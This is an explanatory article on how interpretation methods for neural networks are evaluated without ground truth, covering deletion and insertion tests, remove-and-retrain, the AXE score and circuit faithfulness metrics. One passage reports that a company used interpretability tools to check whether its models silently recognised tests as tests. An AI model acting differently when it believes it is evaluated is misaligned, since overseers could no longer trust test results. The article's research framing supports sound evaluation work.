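# Indirect evaluation of interpretation methods and how to limit its influence on research conclusions

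## What it means to evaluate an explanation indirectly

Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model behaves as it does. This is hard to work out because a training procedure written by engineers sets the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. An interpretation method takes a trained model and produces an explanation of it, which is a statement, score or diagram meant to show why the model gave some output or what some part of it does.

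Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced an interpretation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with examples that looked right, and one in five ran a study with users. Looking right is a weak test, and researchers have since proposed many others. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on tests that need no human participants and sorted them into 41 groups. Many of these tests check for some consequence that a true explanation ought to have, without ever comparing the explanation itself with the truth.

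### Three kinds of explanation

An *attribution* scores each feature of an input by its importance to one output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "indigo bunting", the attribution might be a heat map with its highest values on the bird's body.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In the standard example, indirect object identification, a language model continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the circuit is the part of the network said to pick out the right name. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this circuit with 963 connections.

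The remaining kind comes from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "borzoi detector". This example comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

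### Why there is no answer key

An evaluator can score a fracture detector against X-rays that radiologists have already read, but has no such benchmark for explanations. In the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar says that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that simulated data can supply only something resembling it.

In the notation of Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, a method Φ takes an input *x*, a model *f* and its output *ŷ*, and returns an explanation:

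Φ(*x*, *f*, *ŷ*) = *ê*

An evaluator needs the correct explanation *e* to compute the error of *ê*, but nobody has *e* for a neural network. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes this as a contradiction, because if researchers could extract the true importance of each feature from a black box, the model would not be a black box and they would not need the explanation.

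Asking an expert for *e* does not help. A radiologist can circle the part of a scan that shows disease, but the circle reflects the radiologist's reasons, and the model may have reached the same answer from something else in the image. Hedström and colleagues extend this warning to artificial datasets whose designers know in advance which features matter, because a model trained on the data may still reach its answers in some other way.

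Anyone who has a network's weights can list every number in it and every step of its arithmetic, so the phrase "black box" can mislead. Researchers lack an account of that arithmetic at a level a person can follow, and more than one account may fit. Barez and colleagues describe how three teams explained networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues gave the first account in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader one. If careful reverse engineering of such networks can need two corrections, a single inspection of a large language model is unlikely to settle which account of it is right. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

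The answer key also tends to be missing where people most want an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of language models, gives the example of the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The company used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model had recognised a test as a test without saying so. No independent record shows whether a model had done this, so the company hedged most of its examples in the cards.

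### Direct and indirect evaluation

*Direct evaluation* compares an explanation with ground truth, meaning the model's actual reasons or mechanism, known independently of the explanation. *Indirect evaluation* checks for a consequence that should follow if the explanation is correct, without access to ground truth. For example, if an explanation is right that the bunting's body decided the label, painting over the body should lower the classifier's confidence. An evaluator can test this without knowing what decided the label. Direct evaluation is possible mostly on test cases built so that the answer is known.

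This use of the words is not standard. It follows Akhavan Rahnama, who calls tests that delete features or add noise "indirect" because they contain no notion of ground truth. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) instead calls an evaluation "direct" when people look at explanations and judge them, and "indirect" when it is done through an application task, such as locating an object in an image. A person's opinion of a heat map is therefore direct evidence under that definition but indirect under Akhavan Rahnama's.

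Other writers speak of proxies, or of "functionally grounded" evaluation. Both expressions go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who distinguished three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. In Molnar's example, radiologists try out the fracture-detection software with its explanations.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, usually lay people, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input.
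- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

None of the three levels requires ground truth, so all three are indirect in Akhavan Rahnama's sense. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim say that application-grounded evaluation directly tests the objective people built the system for, and they are right if that objective is better diagnoses. The radiologists' results are direct evidence that the explanations are useful, but only indirect evidence that they are correct.

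The meaning of "functionally grounded" has also changed. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) applies the term to any check of how well an explanation reflects the model, while *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes functionally grounded scores as working "without a direct notion of correctness". Readers therefore have to check what each evaluator measured.

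Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxies suitable once studies with people had validated the model or property in question. They also listed the question of which proxies fit which applications as an open problem. Nine years later, *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in the field, argues that researchers often optimise proxy scores without checking whether they correlate with usefulness in any application.

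### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model does, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation would leave the judge worse off than one that looked like nonsense.

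There is no ground truth for whether an explanation is faithful, and human judgment cannot replace it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Good results with users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that explains each decision about a text with a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the first kind of map and distrust the second, and their own decisions improve, even though every map is false by design.

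The opposite case also occurs. AlRegib and Prabhushankar show two heat maps for a scan from a COVID patient, both of which miss the region that shows the disease. When they masked the scan according to each map and fed it back to the network, the network still classified it correctly. They conclude that it had learned to give the right answer from the wrong features. If so, the maps looked bad because they accurately showed which features the network used. But a faulty method could also produce a heat map that highlights an odd place, and as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a person looking at the map cannot tell a faulty explanation from a flawed model.

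Unfortunately, several scores meant to measure faithfulness are also called "faithfulness." An explanation can score high without being faithful, so inferring faithfulness from a high score needs an argument.

### From a score to a conclusion

An explanation *A* has a true quality *D*(*A*), which is how well it matches the model's real reasons. Evaluators can't observe *D*, so they measure a score *S*(*A*) instead. A typical paper reports that *S*(*A*) > *S*(*B*) and concludes that *D*(*A*) > *D*(*B*), meaning that the new method explains the model better than the old one. This conclusion follows only if *S* ranks the explanations in the same order as *D*.

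This condition only requires *S* to put explanations in the same order as *D*, so the two need not share a scale or have similar values. But the order has to hold among the explanations the researcher is comparing, which are usually similar in quality. A score that separates good explanations from very bad ones may not rank these correctly.

Geng and colleagues, for example, altered known circuits to produce many candidates of the same size, then measured how often the worse of two circuits had the higher score on the usual faithfulness measure. They called a circuit worse if it less often gave the full model's answers on unseen prompts, which is a stand-in for *D*. On one task, with a network whose mechanism was known, no altered circuit scored higher than the true one while behaving worse. But when two altered circuits were compared, the worse one scored higher in 4.5% to 18.2% of pairs,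 depending on which signals replaced those outside the circuit. A more thorough search for circuits would not fix this, because a search returns whatever scores highest.

*S* and *D* can come apart in at least four ways.

Most tests disturb something, which puts the model in conditions that never occur in ordinary use, and the model sometimes reacts oddly. Geng and colleagues scored the same pairs of circuits for indirect object identification twice, changing only the replacement signals. The worse circuit scored higher in 6.1% of pairs when the signals came from other prompts, and in 24.7% when the signals were averaged. A bad result may therefore be due to the explanation or to the model's response to the test, an uncertainty that Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem.

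A score can also reward a property other than the one it is meant to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat maps score well on user performance because they signal when the model is right. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that an SAE can closely reproduce a model's internal activity through a different computation from the model's own. In that case, the accuracy of the reproduction is not evidence about the model's mechanism.

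A score may also be too noisy to rank anything. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured the consistency of scores for the labels that language models write for internal features. It used the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when repeated measurements agree about the differences between features and near 0 when they do not. For simulation, a widely known score, the correlation was negative when only the random draw changed, which means that repeated draws ranked the features less consistently than chance.

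Finally, the judge may err. A score from a person or a language model reflects that judge's mistakes and habits. Dembinsky and colleagues cite findings that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, although the explanation's true quality presumably did not change between raters.

Every indirect test thus rests on an assumption that links *S* to *D*, and Akhavan Rahnama notes that authors mostly leave it unstated. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the faithfulness tests they surveyed to three such assumptions: that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, though they do not vouch for the third. The table lists the assumptions behind the main tests.

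| Test | What the evaluator measures | What has to hold for the result to count |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the input features that an attribution ranks highest | Fall in the model's output | The model treats the damaged input like any other, and features contribute independently |
| Add slight noise to the input | Change in the explanation | Similar inputs with similar outputs have similar reasons behind them |
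| Replace the signals outside a circuit | Match with the full model's output | The circuit works among replaced signals as it does in the intact model |
| Rewrite internal activity with an SAE | Accuracy of the copy; number of active features | A sparse, accurate copy consists of parts that the model itself uses |
| Have a language model predict a feature's activity from its label | Match with the real activity | A label that predicts activity describes what the feature does, and the language model judges well |
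| Have people predict the output from an explanation | Accuracy of their predictions | People rely on the explanation and not on what they already know |
| Have people rate an explanation or work with it | Ratings; performance on the task | What convinces or helps people also matches the model |

Without *D*, nobody can show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is named for. Hedström and colleagues point out that one can still ask whether it is reliable, and they propose two checks. The score should barely change when the input or the model is altered so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and it should change a lot when the alteration is drastic. A score that fails either check is suspect, but one that passes both could still consistently measure the wrong thing.

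Researchers can also compare scores with one another. Hedström and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits pasted over photographs, explained its predictions with three attribution methods, and ranked the methods by two scores that are both meant to measure faithfulness. The Gradient method came first by one score and last by the other. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) cites a similar result from the M4 benchmark, in which common faithfulness scores correlated only weakly and produced contradictory rankings. Two opposite rankings cannot both agree with *D*, so at least one of the scores is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Even when two scores agree, both may be wrong, since scores that delete pixels in the same way can share the same error.

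## Tests that delete or disturb the input

In a deletion test, such as painting over the bunting's body, the evaluator removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

### The deletion test step by step

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution scores each word of the review. The evaluator then:

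1. sorts the words by score, highest first;
2. removes the top *k* words, or puts something neutral in their place;
3. runs the model on what remains and records how far the probability has fallen;
4. repeats this for larger *k* and plots the output against *k*.

If the attribution is right, the curve should fall steeply at first, and more steeply than when words are deleted in random order. The area under the curve summarizes the result in one number, and a small area counts as good. In *insertion*, the evaluator instead starts from an empty input and adds features from most to least important, looking for a fast rise and a large area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that neither test needs human annotation.

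For text, the usual scores are two averages that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on an input of *L* words, *x*₋ₖ for the input without its *k* top-ranked words, and *x*₊ₖ for those *k* words alone. In the form used by Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, with *k* running from 0 to *L*:

comprehensiveness = 1/(*L*+1) · Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₖ)]

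sufficiency = 1/(*L*+1) · Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₊ₖ)]

Comprehensiveness is high if the model's output falls sharply when the top-ranked words are removed. Sufficiency measures the gap between the original output and the output when the model is given only those words, so a low value is better despite the name. Some evaluators compute both for a single set of words instead of averaging over *k*.

### A model with two sufficient reasons

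These scores can mislead even in a tiny model with a known mechanism. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise, so its output doesn't depend on x3. The input is (1,1,1), and deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

Deleting any one feature changes nothing, because x1 and x2 can each produce the output alone. At *k* = 1, therefore, a correct explanation that names x1 ties with a wrong one that names x3. At *k* = 2, deleting {x1, x2} lowers the output by 1, while deleting {x1, x3} still has no effect. The verdict depends on *k*, and averaging over *k* only partly repairs this:

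| Ranking | Fall at *k* = 1 | Fall at *k* = 2 | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness gives the second and third rankings the same score, although the third puts the irrelevant feature first. Sufficiency separates those two but gives the first and second the same score, so both scores are needed to put all three rankings in the right order.

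Real inputs often contain redundant evidence of this kind. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", a review that would still be positive if any one of its three words of praise were deleted.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An evaluator who deletes part of a photograph has to fill the gap with something, such as black, a blur, an average colour or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried 11 such replacements on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suited it.

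The problem also provably exists for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature *i* to zero changes the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, its weight times its value, so the best-scoring attribution ranks features by that product. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input, ranks them this way in a linear model. If the evaluator instead adds random noise to the feature, the output changes by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. The best-scoring attribution then ranks features by weight alone, as the plain gradient does. For the same model with weights (2, 1) and the same input (1, 3), the second feature ranks first under zero replacement, and the first feature ranks first under noise.

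Insertion's rankings barely moved when the replacement changed, while deletion's were unstable. Picard and colleagues also measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from any training image, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images much closer to ordinary ones. Insertion starts from a blank image, so a method scores well if it needs few steps to produce an image that the network represents as similar to its training images. That would make the rankings stable even if they were wrong.

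No replacement they tested both removed the information and kept the image familiar. For most of them, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the replacement. Filling the gap with a generative model can fail by restoring the deleted information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the evaluator deletes the snow, the generative model paints in more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute, for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the layer before the output, and fill gaps from that image. This gave a better compromise than the other replacements, though the computation isn't guaranteed to find the best such image.

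Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed a similar repair for text. A language model suggests many words that could fill the gap, and the evaluator averages the classifier's output over them. The sentences stay natural, but as in the snow example, the replacements can restore the information that was deleted. If a sentence calls a film great and beautiful and its third adjective is deleted, the language model is likely to suggest more praise.

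### Removing and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues addressed the mismatch by training networks on damaged images, so that such images would no longer be unfamiliar. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes a set share of pixels from every image in the dataset, starting with those the attribution method ranks highest, then trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. They trained five networks for each combination of attribution method and share of pixels, to allow for chance differences between training runs.

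A fall in accuracy can then no longer come from gaps the model hasn't seen before, so it shows that the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones could not supply. The procedure worked as intended on artificial data, where accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been deleted and the deletions reached the informative ones.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a new, retrained network. Akhavan Rahnama objects that this network may not represent the one the explanation was about, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as closer to a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. For example, suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 throughout the data, and the original model uses only x1. Setting x1 to zero changes that model's output, so the ordinary deletion test supports the correct explanation. A model retrained without x1 can use x2 instead and lose no accuracy,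 so x1 looks unimportant under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues themselves noted that accuracy may not fall until all the features in a redundant set are removed.

A pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours, so deleting it may remove little information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Two other methods scored slightly better than the researchers' own, and they suspected this was only because those methods produced smoother heat maps. When they blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurry maps persistently score better, both in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD. The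 score probably depends partly on the shape of the map, because following a blurry map deletes whole patches, which a network cannot reconstruct from neighbouring pixels, while following a sharp map leaves some neighbours in place.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama illustrates the blame problem with the network that labels a photograph "indigo bunting". LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, gives high scores to the bird's body. When the evaluator blanks out the body, the network still classifies the picture as a bird, so LIME fails the test. Akhavan Rahnama thinks that LIME was right about the body and failed only because the network's prediction on the damaged picture was unreliable.

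The example assumes that LIME was right, which is in doubt. The network may have relied on the background all along, in which case the test caught a real error. Or the body and the background may each have been enough, like x1 and x2 above. The label could stay unchanged in all three cases, so the deletion test cannot distinguish between them. Researchers also haven't agreed on how large a fall counts as a pass. Akhavan Rahnama observes that typical values differ greatly between datasets and between models.

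The problem extends to tests that disturb the input slightly and watch the explanation instead of the output. The *continuity* or stability score of an explanation method *g* at an input *x* is the largest relative change in the explanation within a small distance ε:

continuity(*x*) = max ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖, over all *x′* within ε of *x*

Some tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. A low value counts as good, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar explanations. But a model can treat similar inputs very differently. If a lender's model applies one rule to incomes below a threshold and another to incomes above it, two applicants just either side of the threshold need different explanations, and a faithful method scores badly for giving them. A method that returns the same heat map for every input gets a perfect score of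 zero.

When the input is text, nearby inputs probably don't mean anything. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, and Harbecke points out that real texts are isolated points in the space of possible lists, surrounded by points that match no text. He raises this as an objection to explanation methods that rely on gradients, but it applies equally to a stability score that adds slight noise to the numbers, because the noisy versions correspond to no text that the model could receive.

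### Explanations built to maximise the score

Deletion scores depend only on the input, the model and the ranking, and whoever produces the explanation has access to all three. They can therefore search for the ranking with the best score and use it as the explanation. Zhou and Shah call a score that allows this *solvable*, and contrast it with ordinary testing, where a classifier has no access to the correct labels.

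They tested it on a classifier of film reviews, aiming to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The average review had 19 words, which allow about 10¹⁷ rankings, too many to check. A beam search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word, and repeats until the rankings are complete. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.020, against 0.033 for LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at a time still beat LIME on the combined score and ran more than ten times as fast.

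If these scores measure the quality of an explanation, researchers should stop designing other methods and run the search instead. Anyone who thinks that is wrong needs more than a high score to show that a method is good.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs that their explainer merely exploited the score, and found few. It did well on most other deletion scores. They also trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and inserted words that gave the label away, so that the right explanation was known. Both their explainer and LIME always found the giveaway when it was a single word. When it was a whole sentence, inserted in positive and negative reviews alike, 67% of the words their explainer ranked highest were correct. The plain gradient reached 70%, even though its comprehensiveness on the original task was much lower, at 0.327.

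On images, optimising heat maps for a test score can make them misleading. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, adjusted heat maps directly to maximise the insertion score. With ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, they reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of eleven established methods. The maps were fragmented and noisy, and their deletion score was the worst in the comparison. Zhang and McMillan then ran the same optimisation on an all-black image, which contained nothing to explain. On five convolutional networks, it produced patterns that the network assigned to the requested category in 92.8% to 100% of cases, so the optimisation was creating evidence that the image did not contain. When they switched off the internal channels that supported the original prediction, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with 36% to 46% for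 the other methods they report.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also optimise the area under the insertion curve, and their results are closer to Zhou and Shah's than to Zhang and McMillan's. They train a second network to produce the heat maps, and report that its maps also do well on stability and other measures. The results may differ because some of the searches are more constrained than others. Zhou and Shah's search can only reorder whole words, and Møller and colleagues' network has to learn one procedure for many images, whereas Zhang and McMillan's optimiser tunes a separate mask for each image, much as attackers craft images to fool a classifier. Nobody has compared the three under the same conditions. Zhang and McMillan recommend pairing insertion with a second check, such as the black image, before taking a high score as evidence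 of faithfulness. They found the exploit with black, blurred and single-colour replacements, and say that more realistic ones might limit it.

Zhou and Shah add that, conversely, an evaluator can turn any explanation method into a score by measuring how far other explanations lie from its output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, do something similar with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0, so they handle the spare reason correctly. But calculating them still requires replacements for the missing features (Zhang and colleagues use the average pixel value), and the evaluator must justify using Shapley values as the standard.

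### How far the scores disagree

In recent comparisons, the choice of score often determines which method ranks first. Zhang and McMillan report average scores for the eleven established methods, with ResNet50 on ImageNet. In those averages, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion is about −0.75, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Integrated Gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies networks that outline objects in images, also found that the two scores rank methods differently. Insertion tended to favour broad maps in that study, and the researchers decided against ranking methods by it alone.

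The same pattern appears on a smaller scale with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces an attribution method and a new score. The method does well on that score but slightly worse than others on insertion. The researchers blame its dense heat maps, in which a little noise changes how the words are ranked.

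*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how different scores ranked the same methods. Five of the scores correlated strongly with each other, including sufficiency and the image version of comprehensiveness. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other scores. Similar scores can share the same errors, though, which may be why the five scores correlated.

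Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Infidelity treats the attribution scores φ as a forecast. The evaluator subtracts a random disturbance *I* from the input and compares the predicted change in the output with the real one:

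infidelity = average of (φ·*I* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])²

They attribute most of this disagreement to an ambiguity in "accurately reflects the model" rather than to measurement error. The phrase doesn't specify what an explanation says about the model, and each score is based on a different interpretation. In the three-feature model, for example, the set {x1} has perfect sufficiency, since x1 alone produces the output, and zero comprehensiveness, since the output stays the same without it. Both results are correct. If the evaluator measures infidelity by deleting one feature at a time, the best possible attribution is (0, 0, 0), because no single deletion changes the output.

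Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should choose a score to suit the purpose of the explanation and defend that choice. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. This advice is sensible, and it rules out simply calling one method "more faithful" than another, but it does not address all of the disagreement. Picard and colleagues found that rankings from a single score changed with the colour used to fill the gap left by deletion, and the purpose of informing an applicant gives no reason to prefer one colour over another.

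### AXE: scoring explanations on real inputs only

If altered inputs cause so much trouble, an evaluator could try to do without them. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for scores of attributions:

- *Local contextualization*: inputs differ, so a score must not always favour the same explanation for all of them.
- *Model relativism*: models differ too, so a score must not always favour an unchanged explanation when the model changes.
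- *On-manifold evaluation*: if only the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes, the score of an explanation for a real input should stay the same.

The continuity score violates the first principle, because it is best when explanations never vary. Deletion scores violate the third.

Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, is based on the idea that important features should predict the model's output. For each input, the evaluator finds the *k* real inputs in the dataset that are most similar to it, comparing only the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest. The evaluator then predicts the model's output for the original input by a vote among the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is correct.

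One example uses four clusters of points around (±2, ±2) and a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 is positive. At the point (2, 2), neighbours chosen by x1 all have the output 1, so an explanation that names x1 scores about 1.0. Neighbours chosen by x2 are evenly split between the two outputs, so an explanation that names x2 scores about 0.5. PGI, by comparison, adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures the change in the output. It is zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to make x1 negative, and noise that wide often produces points outside all four clusters.

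Rawal and colleagues' main experiment concerns *fairwashing*, the use of an explanation to hide discrimination. They used models that an earlier research team had built to mislead LIME or a related method, SHAP. These models decide credit or criminal-justice cases by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but an irrelevant "foil" feature determines their output on the synthetic inputs that LIME and SHAP use. The researchers wrote correct explanations that cite the protected attribute and false ones that cite a foil, then checked which kind scored higher.

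AXE scored the honest explanations higher in all ten comparisons. PGI failed to do so in three, and PGU, its counterpart for unimportant features, failed in seven. On a German credit dataset, with the model built to fool LIME, PGI scored the honest explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE scored them 1.000 and 0.680. This is good evidence against PGI and PGU, because the evaluators knew what drove the models' decisions. However, the comparison favoured AXE, because the models had been designed to mislead tools that use synthetic inputs, and AXE uses none.

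AXE also fails to distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one in the three-feature example. If all eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3 are equally common, the output is 1 for every input with x1 = 1 and for three out of four inputs with x3 = 1. With enough neighbours, both votes are therefore 1, and the two explanations tie again at (1,1,1). Zhou and Shah's argument also applies to AXE, because anyone with the data and the model's outputs can search for the features that maximise the AXE score.

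A more serious difficulty is that a feature can predict a model's output without helping to produce it. The same objection applies to *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which builds a predictor from the explanation and tests how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. AXE exposed the foils in Rawal and colleagues' experiment because they predicted the output clearly less well than the protected attribute did. Suppose instead that a lender's model decides by sex, and that occupation closely tracks sex among the applicants. An explanation that names occupation would score almost as well as one that names sex, so someone who wanted to hide the discrimination would have good reason to name occupation.

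## Tests that replace signals inside the model

Evaluators delete words or pixels to test an explanation of which parts of the input matter. A circuit instead explains which parts of the network matter, so they test it by keeping its connections, overwriting the signals on all the others, and checking whether the output stays the same.

### Scoring a circuit

Take the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On the prompt about Mary, John and the drink, the intact model favours "Mary". To score the circuit, an evaluator:

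1. runs the intact model on the prompt and records the probability of every possible next word;
2. picks a replacement for each signal that travels along a connection outside the circuit;
3. runs the model again with the replacements in place, while the components inside the circuit compute as usual from whatever reaches them;
4. compares the two sets of probabilities and averages the result over many prompts.

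In *resampling*, the replacement comes from another prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice. *Mean ablation* uses the signal's average over many prompts, and *zero ablation* uses zero.

For the comparison, Geng and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With *p*_M for the intact model's probabilities and *p*_S for those of the circuit *S*, the score is

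F(*S*) = − average over prompts of Σ *p*_M(*y*) · log[*p*_M(*y*) / *p*_S(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words *y*. The best possible score is 0. If the intact model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, a circuit that gives 0.8 and 0.2 scores about −0.04, and one that gives both names 0.5 scores about −0.37.

Other scores use the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common normalised form, in which *m* is the measured quantity, *C* the circuit, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with everything replaced:

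faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 1. A second score, *completeness*, applies the same replacement to the circuit instead. It is 0 if the rest of the model then performs no better than a model with everything replaced.

Researchers take a high faithfulness score to show that the circuit contains what the model needs for the behaviour. They often also conclude that the model works this way in ordinary use, but that doesn't follow, because they measure the score while the signals outside the circuit are replaced.

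### What the replacement removes

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the score depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect object circuit by hand, had replaced the outputs of whole components with averages and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues instead replaced signals on individual connections, which matches how Wang and colleagues had described the circuit. The median score then rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%.

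The result also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gave much higher figures, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Part of this sensitivity arises because resampling and mean ablation remove only information that varies between prompts, while zero ablation also removes whatever stays constant. Miller and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a tiny network compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program but resampling it changes nothing, so it belongs to the correct circuit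 only under zero ablation. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small trained language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activity with values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the values hardly varied from question to question. The zeroing result shows that the model needs these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information specific to any one capital, such as Paris.

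Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. This is a good reason to report the replacement along with the score, but it doesn't justify every difference between scores. Some evaluators keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the circuit leaves out, so they score a larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the proposed circuit.

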